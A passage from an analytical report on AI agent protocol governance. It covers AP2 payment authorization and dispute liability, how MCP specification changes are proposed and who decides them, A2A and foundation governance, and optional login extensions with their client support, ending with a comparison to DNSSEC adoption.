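| Payment Mandate | User, or agent within approved limits | The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, verifies it before releasing payment details |

AP2 requires the user's consent screen to run on deterministic code, with no language model involved. Limits approved in advance must name the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them cannot use them without the matching private key. AP2 only recommends a short expiry time. The user's signature is also not always backed by a credential the user holds, because a verifier may rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead. In a dispute, the company whose agent made the mistake might then be the one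 vouching for the customer's approval.

These rules are far stricter than MCP's, partly because of who bears the loss. Under Regulation Z, a US consumer credit rule, a cardholder can dispute goods that were not delivered as agreed. The card issuer credits the customer after a reasonable investigation, but the merchant bears the loss in practice, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). In the model, the merchant's *s* is close to 1. Merchants therefore have good reason to want proof of what the customer approved, and AP2 requires them to check it before completing a sale.

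Google's position fits the simple version of the argument less well. The payments company Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* reports that no rule makes the agent platform liable. Large merchants can shift the risk to the platform by contract, but Goodwin doubts that smaller ones have the leverage. A platform that pays for few mistakes has little direct reason to demand signatures. But it needs merchants and banks, which can refuse its agents' purchases, so *gV*, the value lost when others refuse to connect, probably explains Google's choice better than *spH*. Shopper demand may matter too. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) cites a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorize payment.

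AP2 does not specify who pays when a purchase is disputed. Its first version listed the evidence for common disputes, such as an agent picking blue shoes instead of red, but left each payment network to write its own liability contracts. Version 0.2 leaves the details of dispute resolution out of scope. The networks have only begun to write rules for agent payments. Chargeflow reports that Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for the actions of a registered agent provider but set no procedure for agent disputes. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* finds that liability on Mastercard's network still has to be determined from rules written without agents in mind.

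The signed evidence may not reach the people who decide a dispute. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorized, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* found no field for a mandate's contents in the public dispute guides. EMVCo, the technical body for card payment standards, has proposed services that would let merchants, banks and networks retrieve the customer's authorization.

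Signatures can also move losses onto the person least able to prevent them. Anderson warned in 2001 that digital signature laws shifted the risk of forgery from the bank that built the system to the person who had supposedly signed. Under AP2, a shopper who quickly approves a cart with the wrong shoes has signed evidence against their own complaint. The agent's developer is best placed to prevent the wrong pick, but how the agent works out what the user wants is outside AP2's scope. Wagman (2026) draws the distinction in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*: "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." AP2 fits the pattern Anderson's argument predicts, with strict checks where merchants and banks could lose money and few rules on the quality of the agent's choices.

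AP2 doesn't yet show that a strict protocol can spread. It is an optional extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol, which covers the purchase as a whole, and AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes truly agentic transactions as still in the near future. Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) gave the work to a payments group chaired by people from Mastercard and Visa rather than from the merchants who usually bear the loss.

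## Who decides what the specifications say

Eight people from five companies decide what the MCP specification requires. Four of the eight work for Anthropic, including the two who can veto any decision. A2A has a committee with one seat for each of eight companies. Neither group has a seat for the people whose records an open server might expose.

### One proposal, step by step

Suppose an engineer at a hospital wants MCP to require a credential from every caller of a remote server, unless the operator has explicitly marked the server as public. The engineer has to write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP), a design document that sets out the new rule and the reasons for it. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a SEP for any incompatible change and for anything controversial, "such as a change to how authorization works".

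The proposal can stall before formal review because it needs a sponsoring working group, a team of contributors that develops solutions for one area of the protocol. An interest group on security could help the engineer frame the problem, but interest groups cannot sponsor a SEP. If no working group covers the area, someone has to form one. The Core Maintainers, who vote on every SEP, can also sponsor proposals but normally sponsor only their own. Previously, a single Maintainer could sponsor a proposal under the Model Context Protocol contributor ladder, which defines the project's roles.

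Without a sponsor, the engineer's text stays a draft outside the formal process. After 180 days the Core Maintainers mark it dormant and close it, though the engineer can reopen it if a working group later agrees to sponsor it. When the Core Maintainers reject a SEP, the author gets recorded feedback to use in revising it. But nobody has to explain why a dormant proposal found no sponsor, so an unpopular security rule could disappear without anyone having to argue against it.

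Model Context Protocol (2026), the roadmap updated in November, sets out the Core Maintainers' plans for the next six to twelve months. Proposals outside its priority areas wait longer and have to meet a higher standard.

The engineer would also hear the standard advice to try an idea as an extension first, if it can be written as one. An extension is optional and works only when both sides support it, so it cannot make a login compulsory. A cautious working group might still ask for something that fits the format, such as a label declaring that a server requires a credential. The label would help clients choose between servers, but it would not make open servers require credentials.

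The engineer must next build a working prototype, because the Core Maintainers do not accept pseudocode. It could be a copy of an official SDK, modified so that its servers refuse to start on a network address without a login. An experienced programmer could probably build this in a few days. Evidence is harder to get. The proposal must state how badly the change would break existing software, and it can be rejected if its reasons are weak. But the Model Context Protocol deprecation policy acknowledges that the project has no shared telemetry. The engineer could scan the public internet for open servers but would miss those inside companies, like the weather server.

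If the sponsor considers the proposal ready, it goes on the agenda of the Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks. They look for a working prototype, a clear benefit to the MCP ecosystem, community support, and a fit with the roadmap and design principles. Opponents could object that the proposal conflicts with the principle that servers should be extremely easy to build, and the engineer could reply that marking a server as public takes one line. The group can accept the SEP, reject it or send it back for changes. In March 2026 the MCP maintainers planned to let trusted working groups accept SEPs in their own areas, because full review by the Core Maintainers had become a bottleneck. Under the current guidelines, the Core Maintainers still decide.

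In the Model Context Protocol project, a Lead Maintainer can veto any decision, even one that a large majority supports. The project's governance page gives the role's informal name as "Benevolent Dictator for Life". Lead Maintainers should explain their reasoning publicly, but nobody in the project can overrule them.

### From an accepted rule to a published one

After a proposal is accepted, its author must still write the final text and complete a reference implementation before the specification changes. Someone must also write a conformance test, since the new rule would change how servers visibly behave.

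The test comes with a traceability file that lists every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal and maps each to a check or to a documented reason for having none. For the engineer's rule, a test program could send `tools/list` to a remote server without a token and pass the server if it returns a 401. The exception for public servers is harder to test, because a program can check that an operator has marked a server as public but not that the data behind it are fit for strangers to see.

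This requirement makes authors write testable rules. A new MUST with a word as vague as "proper" would be hard to test. But the requirement covers only what a SEP adds, so the existing MUST on "proper access controls" can remain without a test. Authors do not have to map OPTIONAL to anything. The maintainers also exempt recommendations for hardening software, so an author could avoid the test by turning a firm rule into advice. And the test only has to pass on the reference implementation, which does not show how a company's own server behaves.

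The remaining obstacle is the calendar. In November 2026 the Model Context Protocol maintainers moved to two releases a year, generally on the last Tuesday of March and September. A proposal that the engineer starts in December 2026 would almost certainly miss the revision due on March 30, 2027, because its contents must be complete by mid-January. For the September revision, the schedule works out roughly like this:

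| Date in 2027 | Stage | What it means for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | Planning begins | The working group puts the idea forward |
| Late March | Core Maintainer reviews begin | Seven or eight meetings remain before the freeze |
| Mid-July | Soft freeze | The SEP, with its test, must be final |
| Mid-August | Test versions of the main SDKs | Developers find out what breaks |
| Late August | Hard freeze | Only critical security fixes and release-blocking defects can still change the text |
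| September 28 | Release | The rule applies to servers that adopt the revision |

A proposal that misses the soft freeze waits for the next revision, in this case March 2028. If an SDK is late, the maintainers will publish the specification anyway and document the gap. The new rule could therefore be in the published specification before the library that most developers use supports it.

### Withdrawing an option already in use

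Many operators already run open servers, so the maintainers might prefer to phase them out. Under the deprecation policy they adopted in 2026, they announce the earliest date on which they may remove a deprecated feature, and the feature still works in the meantime. The policy may not apply here, because it covers features and requirements, while open access exists because the maintainers let developers leave something out. The maintainers could argue that a new MUST needs no waiting period, though operators would probably object.

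If the policy does apply, open access has to stay deprecated for at least twelve months, counted from the release in which the deprecation takes effect. If that release is the revision of September 28, 2027, the maintainers could remove open access only in a revision published on or after September 28, 2028, when the period ends. But that month's revision would be due on the last Tuesday, September 26. Read literally, the policy would therefore delay removal until March 2029, unless the maintainers published the September revision two days late.

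The Core Maintainers can shorten the period to ninety days for an active security risk. They can do this only if there is a published advisory or documented attacks, and if the risk cannot be reduced in place. The engineer would struggle to meet the second condition because any operator can add a login.

While preparing a release, the Core Maintainers decide whether to remove a deprecated feature, and they can leave it deprecated indefinitely. A July copy of the register of deprecated features showed no removals under the policy (Model Context Protocol, 2026). It still listed HTTP+SSE, an early method of connecting over the web that the maintainers replaced in March 2025.

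Before the policy, they could act much faster. They added batching, which let a client send several messages at once, in March 2025 and removed it in June, without a deprecation period to give developers time to adapt. The policy prevents such surprises, but it also keeps a weak option in the specification for at least another year.

Software libraries can keep deprecated features working even longer. The best-supported official SDKs, which the project calls Tier 1, must mark deprecated features in their code and should warn developers who use them, but they don't have to drop a feature when the maintainers remove it from the specification. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the documentation for the Python SDK, all five features that the July revision deprecated still work in that SDK and carry a warning.

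The policy left open how long an SDK must support older revisions. If an SDK supports only the newest, a developer who rarely updates could go from a version released before a feature was deprecated to one released after it was removed, and never see a warning. To prevent this, the policy proposed that Tier 1 SDKs support every revision from at least the past twelve months. But large implementers have complained that supporting old versions indefinitely creates "corrosive tech debt". Developers who use no official SDK and do not read the changelog get no warning in either case.

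Supporting old revisions for a long time also creates a security risk. A server that stays on the July 2026 revision could keep answering everyone and still conform to that revision. The engineer's rule would protect people from such a server only once clients refused to use that revision.

### Who holds the posts

The two Lead Maintainers belong to the Core Maintainer group, which makes eight people in all.

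| Person | Post | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Paul Carleton | Core Maintainer | Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core Maintainer | OpenAI |
| Clare Liguori | Core Maintainer | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core Maintainer | Microsoft |
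| Kurtis Van Gent | Core Maintainer | Google |

The positions are those listed on the governance page in late 2026. Five of the employers come from two of the project's own announcements earlier that year: Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) and the April post that introduced Liguori and Delimarsky in their new roles (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) places Soria Parra and Carleton at Anthropic, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* lists Cooper at OpenAI.

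MCP's governance rules reserve posts for "individuals, not companies", so a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the post, and an employer cannot replace a maintainer with someone more compliant. This protects someone like Delimarsky, who worked at Microsoft before joining Anthropic. Under the contributor ladder, people are also expected to put the project's interests above their employer's.

However, the rule does not limit how many maintainers one company can employ. The project's main safeguard against capture applies near the bottom of the hierarchy, where a new Member needs two sponsors from different organizations, unless a Core Maintainer sponsors them alone. No similar safeguard applies to Lead Maintainers, who can appoint and remove Core Maintainers directly. Lead Maintainers serve for life, and when one leaves, any remaining Lead Maintainer appoints the successor.

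Anthropic's employees hold four of the eight votes, one short of a majority. Voting together, they could not pass a SEP, but they could stop one. The other four maintainers could not call a vote on limiting the veto, because only Lead Maintainers may propose changes to the governance rules. Such a change then needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company.

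None of this shows that Anthropic tells its employees how to vote. Maintainers have to record decisions and the discussion behind them on the project's Discord server, so a pattern of voting along company lines would be fairly easy to spot. The five employers also might not oppose the engineer. They are large companies that already run login systems, so a compulsory login would be much less work for them than for a hobbyist. On the other hand, their AI products become more useful as developers build more servers.

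### What the foundation's members pay for

The Agentic AI Foundation hosts MCP, and companies pay to join it. Its membership grew from fewer than 40 in December 2025 to more than 250 by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation's *Members* page lists prices and benefits. Platinum membership costs $350,000 for companies already in the Linux Foundation and comes with a guaranteed seat on the governing board. All eight places are taken, and Agentic AI Foundation (2025) lists the holders as AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate someone for a shared seat. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies join free but have no vote.

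The board controls the budget, strategic investments, member recruitment and the approval of new projects, but not the text of MCP. When Anthropic donated the protocol, the maintainers wrote in Model Context Protocol (2025) that each project would keep "full autonomy" over its technical direction. The foundation also has a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The Agentic AI Foundation page on the committee lists Anthropic as chair and Microsoft as co-chair. Nalley, who chairs the board and works at AWS, says this committee sets the requirements for new projects and reviews applications. So paying the Platinum fee doesn't give a member a vote on the hospital engineer's SEP.

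All five companies that employ MCP's maintainers are also Platinum members, and Cooper sits on both the board and the Core Maintainer group. The fee probably matters less than staff time. People earn a say over the text by attending working groups, and a company that can spare $350,000 can also pay an engineer to do that for a year.

The Linux Foundation told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally". That fairly describes the board, but it holds for MCP only if the two Lead Maintainers count strictly as individuals, since both work for the same member.

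The foundation could use its powers to promote safer defaults. Its Technical Committee could refuse to host a new protocol that lets unknown clients connect by default, although MCP is already a member project. The Linux Foundation holds the trademarks, so in principle it could reserve the MCP name for products that pass the conformance tests. That would give developers of products other than the SDKs some reason to pass them.

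### A2A's company seats

A2A explicitly gives its votes to companies. According to a March 2026 copy of the Agent2Agent governance file on an unofficial site, AWS, Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow each appoint one employee to the Technical Steering Committee and can replace that person. The project's official first-anniversary announcement, Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), supports much of this. It lists the same eight companies as backers and three of the committee's members with the same employers, but does not describe the committee's seats or voting rules.

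The committee tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. Half the members make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could pass a rule at a meeting of four. Passing one by electronic vote takes five companies. Google, which created A2A, has one vote and no veto. If the engineer's proposal concerned A2A, it would need support from several competing companies, but no single company could block it.

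These seats were initial, and the committee is supposed to choose a permanent composition eighteen months after the project began, unless it picks another date. Techzine reports that Google transferred A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, which puts the deadline at about December 2026. The committee could add a member from outside the industry then.

A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes all the foundation's projects as "governed in the same way". The projects share a board, but a company can replace its representative at A2A and cannot replace an MCP maintainer.

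### The IETF and the rules MCP borrows

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has no company seats or formal membership, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list. The group's chairs look for rough consensus by judging whether the group has properly dealt with the serious technical objections, rather than by counting votes. The IETF has no equivalent of a Lead Maintainer's veto, though a determined minority with a good argument can delay a document for a long time.

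The IETF also has a general policy on security, which MCP lacks. RFC 3365, written by Jeffrey Schiller in 2002, requires IETF standards to include strong security. Implementers must build it in, but the people who run the software may leave it off. This policy falls between MCP's current text and the engineer's proposal.

| Policy | What developers must build | What operators must do | The weather server |
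|---|---|---|---|
| MCP today | No authorization | Nothing | Open, with no login to switch on |
| RFC 3365 | Strong security | Decide whether to use it | Possibly open, with a login available |
| The engineer's SEP | Authorization | Use it or mark the server as public | Closed, unless someone marked it as public |

The RFC 3365 approach would be easier to get through the MCP process, since no existing server would have to turn anyone away. But it would have done less for the employees on the weather server, because the second developer would have needed to notice the unused login and switch it on.

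MCP's maintainers don't have to follow RFC 3365, but they base much of the protocol's security on IETF specifications. MCP uses OAuth 2.1, which has been an IETF draft since 2020. The Client ID Metadata Document, MCP's preferred way for a client to identify itself, is a draft from the same OAuth working group. The rule that ties each token to one server uses RFC 8707, a finished standard that Delimarsky brought into MCP.

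This dependence limits what a SEP can achieve. The Core Maintainers can decide that a server must require a token, but they can't control how soon the companies that run authorization servers will support a new OAuth feature. That is partly why the issuer check is still only recommended for those servers. If the OAuth working group changed one of its drafts, the MCP maintainers would have to follow the change or keep rules that differ from what login vendors build.

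Work on agents at other standards bodies is at an early stage. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) hosts an AI Agent Protocol Community Group. Such groups can publish reports but not official web standards. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from May 2026* (2026) contains 14 messages, some about agent login and identity. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from June 2026* (2026) contains four, including a meeting cancellation. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025 and has a community group on the subject. Engineers have submitted drafts on agent authentication to the IETF, but anyone can submit a draft, and it carries no endorsement.

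### Speed, expertise and the people without a seat

MCP's small group has advantages. Its members published five revisions in twenty months and did not wait for the IETF to finish OAuth 2.1 before building on it. Many also build the clients, libraries and cloud services that must work with the rules, so they are likely to notice when a rule would fail in practice. The hospital engineer might spend years getting the same change through a larger body.

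But the group's knowledge comes almost entirely from people who build with MCP. Anyone can file an issue or join the discussion on Discord, but a newcomer needs at least fourteen months to get a vote. It takes two months of active participation to become a Member, six more to become a Maintainer and another six to become a Core Maintainer. Promotion isn't guaranteed, and few people can give that much time unless an employer pays for it. Under the contributor ladder, Core Maintainers are supposed to consider whether they represent the breadth of the ecosystem, including large companies that use MCP, but the ladder doesn't mention the people whose data those companies hold.

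The criteria for a SEP have the same limitation. Community support means support among contributors, who would have to do the extra work of adding logins. The employees on the weather server would benefit from the rule, but most of them have probably never heard of MCP and would not argue for it.

A single seat for users would not fix this, because its holder would have one vote among nine, no protection from the veto, and little influence without strong technical skills. A change to the SEP template might do more. Authors already have to address a proposal's security implications, even if there are none. The maintainers could also require them to name who bears the loss if a default fails, and require the Core Maintainers to respond to that point when they record a decision. They could also let the foundation's non-profit members sponsor a SEP, so that a patients' group or a university could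 put the engineer's proposal on the agenda when no working group wanted it.

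## Security features published as optional extensions

MCP's maintainers have published two login features as extensions, the optional format they advise contributors like the hospital engineer to try first. Companies can use these features now, without waiting for everyone else to agree, but a client or server won't have them unless its developer adds them.

### How client and server agree on an extension

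Every extension has an identifier, and the official ones begin with `io.modelcontextprotocol/`. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) sets out how the two sides settle which ones to use:

1. The client lists the extensions it supports in every request, since there is no longer an opening handshake.
2. The client may send `server/discover` to get the server's own list. Every server must answer this message, but clients can skip it.
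3. If both lists include the extension, the two sides can use it.
4. If only one side supports the extension, that side must either continue under the core protocol or reject the request with an error.

A client that supports company-managed logins would include this in each request:

```json
"_meta": {
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
  "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
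    "extensions": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/enterprise-managed-authorization": {}
    }
  }
}
```

The empty braces mean the client has no settings to add. Any program can copy these lines, so the server still has to check the client's token.

When a client lacks an extension, the server's developer decides whether the server continues without it or refuses the client. Continuing is harmless with MCP Apps, an extension for showing charts and forms inside a chat, because the user gets plain text instead. But if the server continues without a login extension, an attacker can avoid the stricter login by leaving that extension off the client's list of supported extensions. A security extension therefore protects a server only if the server refuses clients that lack it.

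With the official Python library, a server can refuse clients that lack an extension by adding one line of code, which returns an error naming the missing extension. But Model Context Protocol's *Extensions*, the library's documentation, also tells developers that an extension "must not be the only way the server is usable". That is good advice for an extension that displays charts, but not for one that handles logins. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions*, the project's general guide, expressly allows a server that requires a particular authentication extension to reject clients that don't support it.

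An operator can add some security features to a single server without the client's cooperation. The Python documentation includes a short example extension that logs every tool call, and a developer can use the same hook to refuse calls.

### Why extensions start switched off

According to the general Model Context Protocol guide, extensions are "always disabled by default" until a developer turns them on. The rule comes from *Extensions* (Alexander, 2025), the SEP that created the extension system. It lets SDK maintainers omit any extension and remain fully conformant, but requires those who include one to ship it disabled.

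This rule prevents a new SDK version from adding features that developers never asked for. But it applies to logins as well as charts, so SDK authors can't switch on a login extension for everyone the way they could with the core protocol's OAuth login.

A routine update can also disable an extension that two programs have both turned on. Until an extension is stable, its maintainers may make incompatible changes, and a program that doesn't recognize a revision should leave the extension off. If the server then falls back to the core protocol, the programs continue without the extension's protection.

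### OAuth Client Credentials

MCP's ordinary login opens a browser and waits for a person to consent. A program that runs at two in the morning has nobody to do that. Model Context Protocol's *OAuth Client Credentials* describes how such a program can log in as itself:

1. The operator registers the program's public key with the authorization server.
2. The program writes a short statement with its own identity, the authorization server's address and an expiry time, and signs it with its private key.
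3. The authorization server checks the signature and returns an access token.
4. The program attaches the token to its MCP requests, and the MCP server checks the token and its scopes.

The program can send an identifier and a shared secret instead of a signed statement. This is easier to set up but riskier, because anyone who steals the secret can log in unnoticed until someone replaces it. McAdams (2025), in *Support OAuth client credentials flow in authorization*, recommended signed statements but expected developers in a hurry to use secrets, which many existing login systems support.

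The client and the authorization server must both support this kind of login. The MCP server handles the token mostly as it would any other, and it doesn't have to advertise the extension. The API company Zuplo points out that a developer can fetch the token with custom code and attach it in any SDK that lets them set headers.

According to McAdams, the original authorization text mentioned this flow, but later revisions dropped it, which left MCP with no guidance for programs that run without a user. McAdams proposed restoring it to the authorization specification, but the maintainers now publish it as an extension.

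### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

The second extension, Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, is for companies. The company's identity provider, the system that already handles staff logins for email and other software, controls who may use which server. Under the ordinary rules, each employee connects each server separately, and the security team has no central record of these connections. An employee can also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

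1. An employee logs in to the AI application through the identity provider, and the client keeps the proof of that login.
2. The client asks the identity provider for permission to use a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as the employee's department or role. If the policy allows access, it issues a signed grant called an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
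4. The client takes the grant to the MCP server's authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token.
5. The client uses the token for its calls, and the employee never sees a consent screen for that server.

The identity provider, the client, the authorization server and the MCP server must all support this, and an administrator must set the policy. The company can then approve or withdraw a server for everyone in one place.

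The maintainers write that withdrawing an employee's access takes effect immediately across all clients. This is probably overstated, because the identity provider takes no part in the calls, so a token issued before the withdrawal may work until it expires.

On the weather server, a company could have used this extension to give everyone access to the forecasts but limit the employee list to a few roles, if the developer had created a separate scope for the new tool. But neither extension protects a server that accepts anonymous requests, because its clients never need a token.

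### Which clients support them

Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix*, in its July 2026 edition, listed 11 clients, including ChatGPT, Claude, Cursor and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

| Extension | Clients marked as supporting it |
|---|---|
| MCP Apps | 11 |
| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | 1 (Archestra.AI) |
| OAuth Client Credentials | 0 |

The volunteers who maintain the table track support for the authorization extensions separately from MCP's core login features, so a client with a blank cell may still have login. It may also support the extension. The Model Context Protocol's June announcement that Enterprise-Managed Authorization was stable had already listed Claude and Visual Studio Code as supporting it. Adding Claude's web and desktop applications and Visual Studio Code would bring the count to four of 11. The announcement also named Okta as the first identity provider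 and listed seven companies with compatible servers, including Atlassian, Figma and Supabase.

Most of the clients are applications that a person uses directly, which makes the zero for OAuth Client Credentials less concerning. Zuplo found the column still empty in late July and noted that, according to their documentation, neither ChatGPT nor Claude supports logins without a user. The official Python and TypeScript SDKs do support them, so developers who write their own agents can use the extension. The perfect score for MCP Apps may partly reflect who chose to add a client to the table. The December edition of the Model Context Protocol matrix also covers frameworks, developer tools and gateways, so its totals would not be comparable with July's.

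Even with these corrections, an operator who required Enterprise-Managed Authorization in July would have excluded most of the listed clients. If all 11 clients were equally valuable to a public server, the server would have lost about 64% of that value if four of them were compatible, and 91% if only one was. A company's internal server might lose nothing, because the employer chooses which client its staff use. The extension will probably spread inside companies well before operators of public servers can require it without losing too many clients.

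### Required extensions in A2A

A2A extensions are inactive unless a client asks for them, and A2A's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance* requires SDKs to disable them by default. An agent lists its extensions in its Agent Card. The client names the ones it wants in an HTTP header, and the agent should reply with a list of those it activated.

An A2A card has a standard field that marks an extension as required, which MCP's extension list lacks. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines "required" to mean that the client "must understand and comply" with the extension. The agent should reject callers that don't. A2A's *Extensions* gives the example of an agent that accepts only messages signed by their authors. A caller can read this requirement in the card before it sends any work, as it can with login requirements.

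The field protects only the agent. An agent may ignore a requested extension that it doesn't support, so a caller that depends on one has to check the reply and stop if the extension is missing. By then the agent may already have received the task, so a careful caller would check the card first.

The A2A guide to extensions also prohibits extensions that offer a way around an agent's "primary security controls". If an extension adds a new kind of request, the agent must apply the same login and permission checks to it as to every other request. MCP's nearest equivalent is vaguer. Alexander required extensions to follow the security best practices of whatever area they extend.

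*Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, includes a case where this prohibition matters. An A2A message has no field for the skill the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the caller declares the operation, such as restarting a payments service, so that security software can check it. If the agent treated the declaration as permission, callers could authorize themselves. AGNTCY therefore proposes that a declaration may narrow what the caller is already allowed to do, but never widen it.

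### What the protocols cannot express

An extension system doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the extensions people need. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for rules that a group of agents would need to make a decision together, for example on whether a software design meets a company's compliance requirements. They read the specifications of five protocols as of June 2026 and checked each for six things:

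- membership, meaning rules for admitting and removing participants;
- deliberation, or structured argument and challenge;
- voting;
- a lasting record of dissent;
- escalation to a human;
- an audit trail that nobody can alter unnoticed.

Each protocol got two points for full support of an item, one for partial support and none if the item was absent, for a maximum of 12.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Partly supported | Score |
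|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Handing tasks to other agents | Membership | 1 |
| ACP (Agent Communication Protocol) | Structured messages and negotiation | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Routing messages between agents | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation records on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

None of the five protocols fully supported any of the six items, and all five lacked voting, dissent and human escalation. Kang and Diponegoro concluded that A2A's extension mechanism could in theory carry all six items, but nobody had proposed such an extension. MCP was a worse fit because each agent would have to act as both client and server at once.

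The study did not measure access control, so a protocol could require a login from every caller and still score zero. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the ratings involve judgment, and one of them looks too harsh. They found no mechanism in A2A for escalating to a human, but AGNTCY describes how an A2A 1.0 agent can pause a task to ask for authorization and pass the request up a chain of agents until it reaches a person. A2A doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it, so "partial" would be a fairer rating. MCP's single point is also less justified now, because it rested partly on protocol sessions, which the maintainers removed in July.

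### DNSSEC after twenty years

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into network addresses. An attacker who forges an answer can send users to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, an optional addition, prevents this with digital signatures. The owner of a domain signs its records, and a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, checks the signatures. APNIC Labs' *How We Measure* explains that signing records has little point if no resolvers check the signatures.

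About 20 years after its introduction, DNSSEC is still far from universal. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts validation, the share of use that passes through a resolver that checks DNSSEC signatures, at 36% in 2025, and secure delegation at 7%. A domain has secure delegation when it is signed and the registry above it, such as the one for .com, vouches for its key. CircleID notes that the validation rate depends largely on which resolver internet providers pick for their customers, while the secure delegation rate reflects domain owners' choices.

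A user gets the protection only when both sides take part. If the two choices were independent and people visited all domains equally often, that would happen in about 2.5% of lookups (0.36 × 0.07). Neither assumption is true, so the real share could differ substantially, but a feature with respectable support on one side can still protect very few people. Enterprise-Managed Authorization needs four systems to work together.

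DNSSEC defends well against downgrades. The registry's record shows resolvers that a domain's answers should be signed, so an attacker can't simply remove the signatures, the way one can remove the offer of encryption in STARTTLS, the optional encryption for email. But if the owner never signed the domain, the resolver accepts the unsigned answer.

Much of the slow uptake is due to the work involved, according to an analysis published by APNIC. Domain owners have to pass keys between companies by hand, and a mistake can make a domain unreachable. Several country registries, including those of Switzerland and Sweden, now automate the process. The .com registry, which has 42% of the world's domains, can't do so without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names.

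Financial incentives also seem to help. In 2023, APNIC Labs reported that owners had signed 4.3% of .com domains but around 60% of Dutch .nl domains, and linked the Dutch figure to incentives that included payments. Signing is still growing. Verisign (2026), which runs .com, reported that the number of key records held by registries worldwide rose by 795,410 in under five months.

MCP's extensions could spread faster than DNSSEC, which depends on millions of domain owners. A few companies make the AI applications that most people use, and they could add support in an ordinary software update. But operators, like domain owners, will hesitate to adopt a stricter setting if it can cut off their users.

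### How an extension could enter the core

The maintainers have good reasons to use extensions. Extensions let people try a feature before everyone has to build it. If batching had started as an extension, most developers could have ignored it until the maintainers withdrew it. Extensions can also change faster because, as Alexander wrote, review by the Core Maintainers often takes months.

Some security features are also optional because people need different things. A hobbyist has no corporate identity provider, so requiring Enterprise-Managed Authorization for everyone would be unreasonable. A scheduled program has no user to send to a login page. For ordinary logins by a person, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Extensions* recommends the core protocol alone.

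Extensions also offer a route into the core. In a Model Context Protocol post on the subject, the maintainers describe adoption as a sign that the wider community needs a feature. Since September 2026, an extension has had to pass through defined stages:

| Stage | What it takes to get there |
|---|---|
| Experimental | Backing from a working group or interest group |
| Beta | An accepted SEP and a working version in an official SDK |
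| Stable | A second SEP, a conformance test, and a client and server built independently that work together |
| Core | A SEP that changes the main specification, possible from Beta or Stable |

When a protocol revision moves a feature into the core, the feature applies to every request that uses that revision or a later one, whether or not the client lists the extension. Requests under older revisions still follow the extension's rules, so an attacker could avoid the requirement by asking for an older revision, unless the server no longer accepts it.

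Adoption is a poor way to judge security features. Users can see a chart and ask for it, but they are unlikely to ask for a login extension. Extensions that are off by default also tend to have few users, which looks like a lack of demand. Maintainers could instead ask what harm a security extension would have prevented and how many clients a server would lose by requiring it.

By that standard, OAuth Client Credentials is the better candidate for the core. It uses an established OAuth method, both main SDKs support it, and the core could require it only for programs that log in without a user. Enterprise-Managed Authorization would do more good as a stable extension that all the major clients support, because operators could then require it without losing most of their users.

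If either extension moved into the core specification, the wording of the requirement would matter as much as the move itself. MCP's authorization framework is already in the core and is still optional, so a login extension added to the core as a MAY would leave the weather server as open as before.

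## Developer kits, clients and directories

Developers often copy an SDK's first example and replace only the tool, so the people who write the SDK make many of the choices that the specification leaves open. The official Python SDK is stricter than the specification on some of these choices and looser on others. Under both, a server has no login until its developer adds one, and this was the choice that mattered most for the weather server.

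### What the first example contains

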